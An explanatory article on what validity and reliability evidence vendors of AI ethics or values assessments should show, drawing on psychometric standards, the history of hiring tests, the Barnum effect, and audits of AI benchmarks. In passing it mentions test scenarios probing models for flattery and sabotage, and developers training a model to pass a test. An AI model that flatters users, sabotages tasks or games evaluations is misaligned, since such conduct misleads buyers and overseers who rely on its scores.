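# What validity evidence a vendor's AI ethics or values assessment should have to show

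## What these assessments claim and what counts as evidence

A values assessment is a product that scores, profiles or certifies the ethics or values of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The vendor tests the system or reviews its documentation, then issues a report. The buyer may be a company deciding whether to use the system, or one that wants something to show its own customers. Employers have bought similar tests of job applicants' personality, values and integrity for most of a century. Psychologists have argued over those tests for about as long, and they now largely agree on what a test publisher has to show before anyone relies on a score.

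Suppose a vendor reports that a model "scores 87 for integrity". The example is invented, but real ones look much like it. In UT Austin's *New Publication* (2025), a university notice about a benchmark of ethical reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic, has a score of 90.9. In EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), a later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has 81 points out of 100 and a grade of A. A buyer who acts on such a number makes four inferences:

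1. The score is repeatable. The same model would get about 87 again next week, or with the questions in another order.
2. The score measures integrity, and not general ability or a good memory for ethical phrases.
3. The score predicts conduct. In the buyer's own use, a model with 87 will behave better than a model with 70.
4. The score justifies a decision, such as letting the model handle refunds without a person checking.

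An assessment can support one of these claims without supporting the others. A model might score 87 every time on a test of reciting ethical principles, but that score would not measure its honesty. Or a score might rank models by honesty quite well without showing whether 87 is good enough for paying out insurance claims. Sellers often advertise their assessments as a basis for the decision itself. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body whose scorecards rate the risks of AI models, promotes them as "removing the guesswork and inconsistency from approval decisions".

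### Validity belongs to a use

The usual American reference on these questions is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Its 2014 edition defines validity as how strongly evidence and theory support interpreting a score in a given way and using it for a given purpose. Shepard (2016) stresses that this makes interpretation and use a single idea, so researchers have to validate a test for each specific purpose. Some theorists object that the definition conflates what a score means with whether anyone should act on it, but a buyer needs to know both.

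Vendors can validate a test only for a particular use, not in general. The same set of tasks might be a good basis for choosing three models to examine more closely but a poor basis for deploying any of them unsupervised. The textbook chapter *Validity in Psychological Tests* describes validity as "not a permanent certification attached to an instrument". Each use needs its own argument, which new evidence can weaken.

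The 2014 edition of the *Standards* is still current. AERA has announced a committee to revise it (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). At a members' session in 2026, AERA and NCME were still collecting comments on proposed changes, including some to the material on workplace testing.

The *Standards* name five sources of evidence, and a vendor can draw on any of them. Test content is usually listed first. For this evidence, the vendor defines the construct (the unobserved attribute, here integrity), sets its boundaries, and checks that the tasks sample every part of it. A test containing only requests for help with fraud would miss a model that lies to cover its own mistake.

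Response processes are how a test taker arrives at an answer. *Validity in Psychological Tests* describes interviews that Noble and colleagues held in 2014 with ten- and eleven-year-olds who were still learning English. Some of the children knew the science but got questions wrong because the phrasing misled them. Wolf and colleagues later rewrote a question about compassion until 19 of 20 people understood it as intended, which took six versions. About a quarter of people would have misread an earlier version. Statistics on the answers alone would probably have missed both problems. Language models add a further complication because their training data may include the question, or thousands like it.

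Evidence on internal structure shows how the parts of a test relate to one another. If a vendor reports a single integrity score, models that score higher on one part of the test should tend to score higher on the others. A vendor that reports four subscores should have some evidence that they measure four different things.

Validity evidence also includes how scores relate to other variables. Scores should agree with good measures of the same construct and much less with measures of different ones, such as general ability. They should also relate to a criterion, meaning an outcome outside the test that the buyer cares about. An employer's criterion might be theft or job performance, while the criterion for an AI system's buyer is the system's conduct in deployment.

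The remaining source of evidence is the consequences of testing, planned or not. For example, a buyer might stop checking a system because it carries a seal, or a developer might train a model to pass the test.

Vendors' brochures more often use the older terms content, criterion and construct validity. *Validity in Psychological Tests* links each to a period. Until about 1950, a personality test counted as valid if its questions matched the theory behind it. For the next two decades, what mattered was whether the questions predicted behaviour, whatever the reason. Construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl set out in 1955, then brought theory back by requiring the publisher to show that the score reflected the attribute the test was named for. In the present scheme, content is one of the five sources of evidence, criterion evidence falls under relations to other variables, and construct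 validity has more or less expanded to cover the whole scheme. American employment law still uses all three older categories, and FindLaw's *Personality Testing in Employment* explains that federal guidelines let an employer defend a test by any of them.

A score can predict conduct even if nobody knows what it measures. That might be enough for an insurer, but a vendor who prints the word "integrity" on the report is also claiming that the score measures integrity.

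### Reading a correlation

Much of the evidence is reported as a correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. For example, one could correlate five hypothetical AI systems' scores on an integrity test with the share of each system's tasks, measured some months later, in which auditors found no dishonesty.

| System | Test score | Honest tasks (%) |
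|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 92 |
| B | 70 | 90 |
| C | 80 | 96 |
| D | 90 | 93 |
| E | 100 | 94 |

To get r, take each system's distance from the average score (80) and its distance from the average honesty rate (93), multiply the two, and add up the products. Then divide by a figure for the total spread, which keeps the result between -1 and 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 70 / √(1000 × 20) ≈ 0.49

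Squaring r gives about 0.25, so the test scores account for roughly a quarter of the variation in honesty among these five systems. The relation is loose enough that a buyer who picked the top scorer would get system E, even though C behaved better.

A correlation also does not reflect the level of either measure. If every figure in the last column were 40 lower, the systems would be honest only about half the time, but r would be the same. A vendor can therefore report an excellent correlation without showing the buyer whether even the best model on the list is acceptable.

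### What is on sale, and what the sellers publish

AI ethics assessments differ a good deal in what they examine. Some vendors certify an organisation's practices without testing a model. Others give a model a questionnaire and report a profile. A third group puts models into situations and scores what they do.

The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), a not-for-profit that audits publishers' figures for advertisers, launched a certificate of practices called Ethical AI Certification in April 2025. According to its *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide*, a publisher fills in a checklist covering eight areas, including disclosure, human oversight and privacy, and submits supporting documents. AAM reviews these and checks a sample of the publisher's AI-generated content for the required labels. It advises the publisher on how to close any gaps and issues the seal once they are closed. The first certified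 publisher was the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher*, whose publisher, Mike Blinder, accurately described the result in AAM's September 2026 announcement as "verification that we have policies and procedures in place". AAM now includes the certificate in publishers' membership, and ABC UK announced an international partnership with AAM on 29 October 2026 in *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*.

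This is reasonable as a claim about policies and labels, and a reviewer can check it. The guide's content is based on published industry frameworks, which is a kind of content evidence. It contains no figures on whether two reviewers would reach the same verdict, or on whether certified publishers mislead readers less often than others. Outsiders could not easily produce these figures, because AAM names only the companies that pass. For publishers that train or modify their own models, AAM checks that bias controls are present, which is a lower bar than checking that they work. The main risk is the name, because a reader who sees an "Ethical AI" seal may well assume that somebody tested the AI.

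Other certifiers assess related things. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has accredited the standards company BSI to certify organisations' AI management systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. IEEE, the engineers' association, assesses AI systems more directly. For its CertifAIEd mark, assessors compare a product with a set of ethical criteria. IEEE advertises increased customer confidence as one of the mark's benefits.

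Questionnaire profiles take less work to produce. The *Ethical AI Self-Assessment Report* (2025), the output of a free, open-source tool, is a very simple example. The tool asked qwen3-4b, a small language model, to rate itself from 0 to 100 on a hundred points, such as its trustworthiness with personal data. It asked each question three times, kept the median, and averaged the medians to get 78.23, all in under two minutes. Several questions concern things the model had no way of knowing, including its own uptime, the adequacy of the team that keeps it safe, and whether its developers follow an ethical code. Fifty-five of the hundred answers are exactly 75. Asking three times is a small step towards reliability, meaning the consistency of a score when irrelevant things change, but the report gives only the medians, so readers cannot see how much the answers varied.

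A more ambitious profile is AgentVibes, from the company SpoonOS, for AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). According to Neo News Today's *SpoonOS launches AgentVibes, a personality testing tool for AI agents*, the tool examines an agent on five moral foundations, a set of categories from human moral psychology, and assigns it one of 24 three-letter codes, with names such as "Smart Contract Butler". SpoonOS presents the result as an account of what an agent would do under moral pressure. This prediction needs criterion evidence, and the article mentions none. SpoonOS also writes a fingerprint of each profile to a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can quietly edit. This protects the record against tampering but doesn't show that the profile is accurate.

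Some people who give models questionnaires are more careful. The AI Psychometrics Lab asks a model each question in a fresh conversation, repeats it, and warns readers that researchers want proof of reliability and construct validity before taking differences between models seriously. Gregory Serapio-García, a Cambridge researcher who has worked on such tests, warns in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on a questionnaire and then act aggressively in real tasks.

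Behavioural batteries are an attempt to avoid that problem, and one of them has the fullest published evidence. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, sells safety and alignment evaluations to AI developers. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, its researchers Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from flattery to sabotage. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan cites experience at a start-up accelerator to make the model withdraw its criticism, and the model passes if it maintains the criticism. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, grades each conversation from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

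On content, Petrova and Burden drew the behaviours from recorded incidents, testers' experience and the safety literature, and had people rate 100 of the scenarios. The overall "realism" rating was 4.10 out of 5, but that average includes clarity and relevance, which are not really realism. The two ratings that do measure realism, plausibility and naturalness, were the lowest, at 3.86 and 3.91. On internal structure, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far the parts of a test move together, was very high at 0.978, although Petrova and Burden caution that 24 models are few for an analysis of 37 behaviours. They also found a correlation of 0.72 between the scores and a measure of general capability, so about half the variation in "alignment" is shared with capability.

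The judge model's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score on 50 conversations. Humans and the judge agreed far less on which specific faults had occurred. Their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though the company's public page, Prolific's *Alignment Leaderboard*, reports the same figure as 0.33. Prolific also had three models grade about 450 conversations. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, largely agreed on which responses were better (r = 0.77), but Opus gave an average score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43. With a pass mark of 4, the choice of judge could decide many of the passes, and the correlation would not show this.

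Prolific lacks criterion evidence. Petrova and Burden leave the comparison of scores with incident reports and user complaints to future work, so even the best-documented product here has no direct support for inferring conduct from scores.

EuroSafeAI's certificate page gives much less evidence. It calls the scores preliminary and links to a list of research papers for the methods, which is reasonable for what it labels a research output. The page includes no margins of error, repeat testing or comparison with how the models behave in use. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score is the simple average of 74, 100 and 68, which puts it above the cutoff of 80 for an A. Claude Opus 4.6, with 79, gets a B. Without knowing how much scores vary between runs, nobody can tell whether the two grades reflect a difference between the models.

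### The record in hiring

Employers faced the same sort of evidence much earlier, and expert opinion on it changed more than once. In 1965 the psychologists Guion and Gottier reviewed twelve years of studies from two leading journals. They found it hard to recommend personality measures for most employment decisions "with a clear conscience", as Morgeson, Campion and colleagues (2007) recount in *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts*. Researchers held that view for more than 25 years.

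Many American employers used to screen job applicants with the polygraph, or lie detector. FindLaw's article, by two lawyers who defend employers, puts the total at about four million polygraph tests a year, 70 to 80 per cent of them for hiring. In 1988 the Employee Polygraph Protection Act barred most private employers from this practice. Employers turned to integrity tests, which are written questionnaires with items such as "Do you believe you are too honest to steal at work?" By 1990 an estimated 6,000 organisations were giving up to five million of these tests a year. Publishers had some studies to support them. In one, losses from theft fell by half over 18 months at a group of convenience stores that used such a test in hiring. Other research compared test scores with what applicants had confessed in polygraph sessions, so some of the evidence for the tests depended on the discredited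 method they replaced. There was a long dispute over how far to trust the publishers' research.

Personality tests came back into favor in 1991 after two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many earlier studies. Their estimates of validity were similar to those in previous quantitative reviews, but the researchers interpreted them differently. They concluded that the correlations, after statistical corrections for flaws in the original studies, were large enough to be meaningful, and that employers should use the tests again. By 1995 another group of psychologists had written that the controversy was over, and research on the subject multiplied.

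Morgeson and colleagues were five former editors of the same two journals and the moderator of a 2004 panel at which the editors had debated self-report personality tests. Between them, the editors had reviewed more than 7,000 manuscripts. All but one of the panel saw serious problems with using the tests in hiring. They had met to discuss faked answers, but they thought the tests' poor prediction of job performance was perhaps the larger problem. They advised employers to reconsider the published questionnaires, and researchers to look for ways of measuring personality that did not depend on people's descriptions of themselves.

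## Why a report that feels accurate is not evidence: the Barnum effect

People readily accept a vague, general description as an accurate account of themselves. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after P. T. Barnum, a circus owner who tried to have a little something for everybody. So if a manager tries a personality test before buying it, or asks a colleague to, a report that sounds right is not a good reason to trust the test.

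Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, describes an argument with a night-club graphologist, someone who reads character from handwriting. The graphologist cited his clients' agreement with his readings as proof that his method was scientific. Forer answered that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded, and later showed this with the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their own name on it. Apart from the names, the sketches were identical, with 13 statements such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", taken largely from a newsstand astrology book.

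The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

The students also rated the questionnaire itself, and only one rated it below 4. These ratings had no significant relation to how many of the statements a student had accepted. The harshest critic accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. A buyer might likewise spot several mistakes in a vendor's report and still trust the test.

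### What makes a description easy to accept

By the 1980s psychologists had repeated the experiment many times. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the results in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* and listed the kinds of statement that people tend to accept as accurate descriptions of themselves. Some are vague, and some cover both possibilities, like telling people that they are generally cheerful but get depressed at times. Others are typical of the reader's group, such as telling students that studying is not always easy. Nearly every study that compared favourable and unfavourable sketches found that people accepted the favourable ones more readily.

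It's reasonable for readers to agree, because many of the statements are true of them and they have no other report to compare theirs with. Forer compared such statements to saying that someone has two eyes, which is accurate but doesn't help distinguish that person from anyone else. Almost everyone has almost every trait to some degree, so a useful description has to include how much of a trait a person has relative to other people.

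In a 1972 experiment, people who thought a general sketch was written specifically for them rated it as more accurate than people who thought it was generally true of everyone. Several later studies agreed, though a few found no significant difference. In the same experiment, average ratings were identical whether the sketch supposedly came from a clinical psychologist or a graduate student, and computer scoring made no significant difference either. Dickson and Kelly conclude that the source's status matters mainly when the feedback is unfavourable, because people accept criticism more readily from someone important. Customers can therefore find a favourable report convincing even if the vendor isn't well known.

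Customer feedback can also make reports worse. Some research in the review suggests that clients praise clinicians more for vague, general interpretations than for specific, accurate ones. A vendor that rewrites its reports to please customers could therefore make them vaguer even as its reviews improve.

Some evidence suggests that people can notice when feedback is wrong. In *Gullibility and psychometrics*, Hunt and Biggs (2011) gave 26 employees a standard personality questionnaire with 16 scales. One group received correct feedback. For the other group, the researchers swapped the description of each high or low score for its opposite. Agreement differed significantly between correct and swapped descriptions on 15 of the 16 scales, so these employees were not just agreeing with whatever they read. The sample was small, and the study tested false statements rather than vague ones, so the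 result is compatible with Forer's. It does suggest that vendors should take complaints seriously, because a developer's objection to a specific claim about its model is stronger evidence than another developer's general agreement.

### Testimonials in place of data

In the 1950s, the psychologist Ross Stagner tried Forer's demonstration on people who buy tests for a living instead of students, after a personnel manager told him about a salesman whose selection system seemed to have no supporting data. According to his *My Life and Growth in Industrial-Organizational Psychology*, he gave a short personality test to personnel executives at a conference in Illinois. The next day he handed each of them a copy of Forer's list, with their name on the outside and some items circled in red. About 80 per cent rated the description as highly accurate. He then let them compare copies and gave them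 their real results with a talk about validation.

Two of Stagner's graduate students got much the same result from personnel managers in Detroit in 1978. Stagner doesn't say how many people were in either group, so the 80 per cent is a rough figure. Dickson and Kelly, citing his 1958 publication of the experiment, also report that personnel managers accepted the sketches as readily as students did.

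Meanwhile, some vendors were inviting customers to run much the same demonstration on themselves and treat the result as proof. For a master's thesis, *Predicting Success and Failure in Life Insurance Sales*, Dudley (1974) collected promotional material from firms that sold tests for choosing insurance agents. He didn't attempt a representative sample. One firm asked managers to have an agent, "one you know well", fill in its questionnaire so they could judge its accuracy. Another charged prospective buyers $10 to go through its system themselves. Insta Check suggested testing two employees whose suitability the manager already knew, and enclosed a letter from an investment banker who said its results had been "right as much as 99%". A handwriting firm offered letters from an obstetrician and a clergyman, although in 1970 US federal guidelines on employee selection had ruled out testimonials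 as evidence of validity.

A manager who tries a test on a familiar employee knows whose report it is and what it ought to contain, and will tend to read it that way. If the report is general enough, it will fit good and bad employees alike. So this trial may not be better evidence than a testimonial, even though it sounds more rigorous.

Dudley then compared three of the services' results with how long newly hired agents at a Dallas insurance company stayed and how much they sold. In samples of 20 to 35 agents, the correlations ranged from -0.21 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. Samples this small can easily miss a modest relation, such as the 0.33 that one of the publishers claimed. But another firm, Selection Research, had advertised a correlation of 0.87 between its predictions and later success. Dudley found -0.21 with tenure and -0.008 with sales among 23 agents. By the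 usual calculation, these results are compatible with a true correlation of about 0.4 at most, so the advertised figure didn't hold at this company.

A method's popularity is not good evidence of validity either. Chamorro-Premuzic and Furnham, in *The Psychology of Personnel Selection*, cite estimates from the early 1990s that between 38 and 93 per cent of organisations in Europe used handwriting analysis in selection. Yet when researchers combined 17 studies, graphologists predicted job performance no better than people without their training. Employers probably kept using handwriting analysis partly because many of its rules sound right, such as the rule that small handwriting means modesty. In a 1967 experiment, participants looked at drawings alongside descriptions of the patients who had supposedly made them. They saw a connection between elaborate eyes and paranoia even though the researchers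 had built none into the material. People already associate the two, so they think they have seen them together in the data.

### Reports by AI and about AI

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, studied belief in predictions that supposedly came from AI. They had 238 people fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and then play a simulated investment game. Each participant received fictitious predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half got favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones. Participants rated all the predictions on a 7-point scale for validity, reliability, usefulness and personalisation.

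In Lee and colleagues' study, the estimated validity rating for AI predictions was 5.10 in the reference group, women with a bachelor's degree who received favourable predictions. Ratings were 0.07 points higher for personality-based predictions, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and 0.66 points lower for astrology. Unfavourable predictions were rated 1.19 points lower whatever their source, so flattery made more difference than whether a prediction came from an AI or a horoscope. Participants rated the predictions higher for personalisation than for validity, although the predictions were fictitious. The researchers expected people who think more analytically to find the AI predictions more credible than the others, but found no evidence for this.

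*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) covers the preference for favourable predictions in more detail. The thesis apparently uses the same 238 participants, so it isn't an independent replication.

In all of these experiments, people were reading about themselves, so it is an inference that the effect carries over to developers reading about their models. Developers can check a report against logs and test results, which Forer's students didn't have. But they may be proud of the model, and they usually see only the report on their own model. Seeing only one report is probably the bigger problem, because even a careful reader can't tell from it whether a true statement is also true of every competitor.

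Suppose a profile says that a model "values helpfulness but can be cautious". This has most of the features that persuaded the students. It is favourable, covers both possibilities, and is typical of the group. Developers generally train commercial assistants to help with most requests and refuse some, so the description would fit almost any of them. A more informative statement would be that the model refused 14 of 200 harmless medical questions, while the median for ten similar models was 5. A developer could check that claim and find it false, and a buyer could use it to see how this model differs from the others.

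Three-letter codes and personality types have the same problem if the vendor doesn't publish how often each one comes up. If most agents would recognise themselves in most of the types, assigning an agent one of them gives very little information. Buyers should also be wary of links that merely sound right, such as treating hedged answers as a sign of humility, because a model might hedge everything and still never admit a mistake.

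### A control that vendors can run

Forer thought that confirmation had value only if a variety of predictions could distinguish one client from another. *Science versus the stars* (2008) reports a test in which 52 college students tried to pick out their own personality summary from a pair, one real and one bogus. They did this once with summaries from a standard personality questionnaire and once with summaries from computer-generated astrological charts. The students identified their real questionnaire profiles more often than chance, but not their real astrological ones. When they rated the summaries for accuracy instead, both kinds benefited from the Barnum effect. A satisfaction survey could therefore easily have missed the difference between the two methods.

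A vendor can do the same with developers. It gives each team five unlabelled reports in random order, one on the team's own model and four on other models, and asks the team to pick its own. With 20 teams, guessing would give an average of 4 correct answers. The probability of getting 8 or more by guessing is

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 20, ≈ 0.03

so a vendor could reasonably set 8 as its pass mark, provided it does so before collecting any answers.

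Teams can recognise their own report for reasons unrelated to the model's values. The vendor therefore has to remove names, version numbers and anything else that identifies the model, and use teams that haven't already seen their report. Ideally, each team would work on a different model. The four other models should also be about as capable as the team's own. In Prolific's evaluation, alignment scores shared about half their variation with general capability, so if the models differed widely in capability, a team could find its report just by looking for the right level.

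Eight out of 20 is also not impressive. If five teams recognised their reports and the other 15 guessed, three of the guesses would be right on average, for a total of eight. The vendor should publish the number of correct answers, because "passed" could mean that three-quarters of the teams were guessing.

Failing is not conclusive either. If each team had a 40 per cent chance of finding its report, twice the rate for guessing, fewer than 8 teams would still succeed about four times in ten. Some teams may also not know their model well enough to recognise its report. Dickson and Kelly describe a study in which final-year and graduate students could reliably tell their real personality profile from its opposite, but second-year students couldn't. Second-year students succeeded in a follow-up experiment, and the researchers attributed the earlier failure to a sample of only 17.

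If the vendor passes, it has shown that its reports differ between models in ways that developers recognise, but the reports could still be wrong. A team that has trained its model to sound humble will probably recognise the report that calls the model humble, whether or not the model admits its mistakes. In the same way, someone who knows the popular image of their star sign could pick out their own horoscope even if it isn't true. To find out whether a report is true, the vendor has to compare it with what the model does.

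A buyer without access to 20 teams can ask the vendor for reports on three or four other models and cross out everything that would fit all of them. It can also ask colleagues who use the model whether the report would fit other models equally well. In one of the studies in Dickson and Kelly's review, students who had rated a general sketch as accurate also said, when asked directly, that it would fit their classmates. In another, students rated such a sketch as more accurate than genuine feedback from an established personality test, but less specific to them. A buyer who asks only about accuracy might prefer the worse report.

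### When agreement is useful

Defenders of personality profiles can reply that many customers wanted something to discuss, not a prediction, and that people won't discuss a report they reject. This is a fair point about coaching, and it applies to AI developers too. A team that reads that its model "can be cautious" may look at the model's refusals and find that it is turning away people with ordinary medical questions. The vague report is then useful because the team checked it against the logs, and if it had been wrong, checking would have wasted only an afternoon.

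In a 1974 experiment, people who read an astrological profile describing them as dominant later rated themselves as more dominant. A developer might likewise start to describe its model in the vendor's terms after reading its report, and the vendor shouldn't count those descriptions as confirmation.

Selection and certification lack the safeguard that makes the coaching case reasonable, because buyers often use the report to avoid checking for themselves. A buyer choosing between two models needs to know how they differ, so a statement that is true of both doesn't help. A certifier must be able to reject some models, and a report that every developer would accept as accurate gives it no grounds to do so.

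## Whether the same system gets the same score twice

EuroSafeAI gave one Anthropic model an A and another a B, though their scores were only two points apart. A buyer needs a margin of error to judge whether a gap of that size means anything, and psychologists can calculate one from a test's reliability.

### True scores and error

Classical test theory, the traditional account of measurement error in psychology, treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

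X = T + E

The true score is the average that a test taker would get over endless repetitions of the test. It is "true" only in that sense, and a test that measures the wrong thing has true scores too. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores (the square of their standard deviation, or SD) that comes from differences in true scores:

reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

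Nobody can observe true scores, so testers estimate reliability from correlations. For test-retest reliability, they give the same test twice, some time apart. For parallel-form reliability, they give two versions that are supposed to measure the same thing. For internal consistency, they need to give the test only once, and they compare its parts with each other.

These estimates pick up different errors, so a vendor that reports only one of them may be leaving out the worst. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, rises with the number of parts even if the parts agree no better. For k equally variable parts with an average correlation of r̄,

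alpha = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

By this formula, an average correlation of about 0.55 between Prolific's 37 behaviours is enough to produce its alpha of 0.978. Alpha also doesn't measure error that raises or lowers all the scores in a sitting together, such as one caused by a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything.

To get a margin of error in points, testers use the standard error of measurement:

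standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose that models' scores have an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.80. The standard error of each score is then 10 × √0.20, or about 4.5 points. When two models are compared, both scores contain error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, about 6.3 points. Error alone would produce a gap larger than 1.96 times that, or about 12 points, only 5 per cent of the time. With a reliability of 0.95, this threshold falls to about 6 points. With the same SD, EuroSafeAI's two-point gap would exceed the threshold only if the reliability were above 0.99.

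Reliability also limits how well a score can predict anything. If r_xx is the reliability of the test and r_yy that of the criterion, the highest correlation to expect between them is

maximum r = √(r_xx × r_yy)

A test with a reliability of 0.80 and an incident record with a reliability of 0.60 can correlate at about 0.69 at most, even if both reflect exactly the same attribute. A weak correlation may therefore be due to a poor criterion, and the test might do better against a more reliable one, but the buyer still has to act on the score as it is.

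The usual reliability benchmarks come from a textbook by Nunnally and Bernstein, and Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) summarise them in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*. A reliability of 0.80 is adequate for comparing groups, but for decisions about individuals 0.90 is the "bare minimum" and 0.95 is desirable. Choosing one AI model over another is a decision about individuals, so the higher benchmarks apply.

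A reliability figure also depends on which models were tested. In the example above, the error variance is 20 and the total variance is 100, which gives a reliability of 0.80. If the models were more similar, with a score SD of 6, the same error would give a reliability of only 0.44. Leading models may well be similar. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 150,000 survey queries to each of 106 models and found that advanced ones converge on a narrow set of values. A vendor can therefore get a high reliability by including some very bad models in its sample, even if the test can't separate the three a buyer is considering.

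### Why people change type on the Myers-Briggs

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator is a personality questionnaire with four scales, such as extraversion to introversion. It splits each scale in two, which sorts people into 16 types. In a 1993 critical review, the psychologist David Pittenger reported that about half of people got a different type when they retook the test after five weeks.

The test's publisher, the Myers-Briggs Company, defends it by citing the retest correlations of its separate scales, which are roughly as high as those of other personality questionnaires. The Myers & Briggs Foundation, which promotes the test, adds that people keep at least three of their four letters 75 to 90 per cent of the time, and that changes usually happen on a scale where the person had no clear preference.

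Both sides can be right. If scores on a scale follow a bell curve and the cut is in the middle, the chance of getting the same letter twice is

P(same letter) = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the retest correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For r = 0.85, this is about 0.82. If the four scales are independent, the chance of keeping all four letters is 0.82 multiplied by itself four times, or about 46 per cent, so slightly more than half of people change type. About 85 per cent keep at least three letters, which is within the foundation's range.

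Most of the changes come from people near the middle of a scale, where a small error can move them across the cutoff. Someone just above the cutoff gets the same letter as someone far above it, and the opposite letter from someone just below it. The publisher could avoid most of the problem by reporting scale scores with a margin of error. It does advise people to confirm their "best-fit" type with a trained practitioner, but their agreement is weak evidence that the type is accurate, because Forer's students also confirmed their sketches.

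Measurement error can put a system in the wrong category in any AI assessment that issues types or grades. If an A requires 80 points and the standard error is 4.5, a model with a true score of 81 would miss the A about 41 per cent of the time. SpoonOS's 24 codes for AI agents may be less stable than the scores behind them, and a buyer who sees only the code can't tell how close the agent was to a different one.

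### Humantic AI and Crystal

Some companies sell hiring software that infers applicants' personalities from their documents. Rhea, Markey and their colleagues, most of them at New York University, audited two such products, Humantic AI and Crystal, without the vendors' help. They paid $2,250 for nine months of access to Humantic AI and about $754 for several Crystal memberships, and ran their tests between November 2020 and September 2021. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined so that they could stay independent, which meant giving up any chance of seeing the data and models behind the scores.

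Rhea and colleagues recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects, of whom 89 supplied a resume, 92 a LinkedIn profile and 32 a Twitter account. Both products score people on the four traits of DiSC, a commercial personality model that should not be used to screen applicants, according to its own website. Humantic AI also scores the Big Five, a set of traits with much more research behind it. The researchers changed one thing at a time, as far as they could, and correlated the scores before and after. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the traits.

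| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but about a month passed | Identical scores | 0.96 to above 0.99 |
| File format of the resume | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to above 0.99 |
| LinkedIn link added to the resume | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of resume | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

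Crystal gave the same resume exactly the same scores a month later. But when it scored each person's resume and LinkedIn profile on the same day, those scores barely agreed. So its scores were reproducible, as they would be for any program that applies a fixed rule to the same text, but they weren't a reliable measure of the person.

Both products let employers rank applicants scored from a resume against applicants scored from a LinkedIn profile, so the vendors treated the two sources as interchangeable, even if they contain different information. The evidence does have limits, because the participants were much alike, which tends to lower correlations, and the table's comparison for Humantic AI rests on only 27 people, whose resumes contained no LinkedIn link. Score changes caused by the file format are harder to excuse. Two people's Crystal scores for "steadiness" rose from about 30 to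 about 60 when the resume was a PDF instead of plain text, and two other people's roughly halved. Crystal's median for the trait stayed at 22 or 23, so a vendor that monitored only averages would have missed these changes.

Humantic AI's scores changed when a resume included a LinkedIn link. When the software processed a document containing both an email address and a LinkedIn link, it stored the connection between them. It then returned the same profile for any document containing that address, even if the page was otherwise blank. A retest using a new resume with the same address would have suggested excellent reliability, because the software was ignoring the rest of the resume.

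### What to vary when the test taker is a model

A vendor of AI values assessments can repeat its tests far more cheaply than an employer can. It has at least eight things to vary:

| Source of variation | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Runs the identical prompt again |
| Wording | Rephrases the question without changing its meaning |
| Answer order | Reverses the options or relabels them |
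| Language | Asks the same question in another language |
| System prompt | Changes the standing instructions |
| Conversation | Asks in the middle of a chat about something else |
| Date | Repeats the test weeks later under the same model name |
| Model version | Repeats the test on the next release |

A model's score can vary between runs because the model normally picks each word by chance from a range of likely ones. The amount of variation differs widely between models. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), each model sorted the same set of value statements ten times at the setting that should minimise randomness. The correlation between runs was 1.00 for two Qwen3 models and 0.47 for GPT-5.1. The most consistent models did not necessarily have values structured most like people's.

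*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested the effect of wording on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged who was at fault in each original and in edited versions. Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts. The models also gave a different verdict in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when nothing changed, so most of that 7.5 per cent was probably ordinary noise. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts. Changing the format of the task had a larger effect, and structured versions of the same task agreed on only 67.6 per cent of verdicts. That comparison used equal numbers of each type of verdict, including the ambiguous ones that flip most easily, so agreement on typical posts may be higher.

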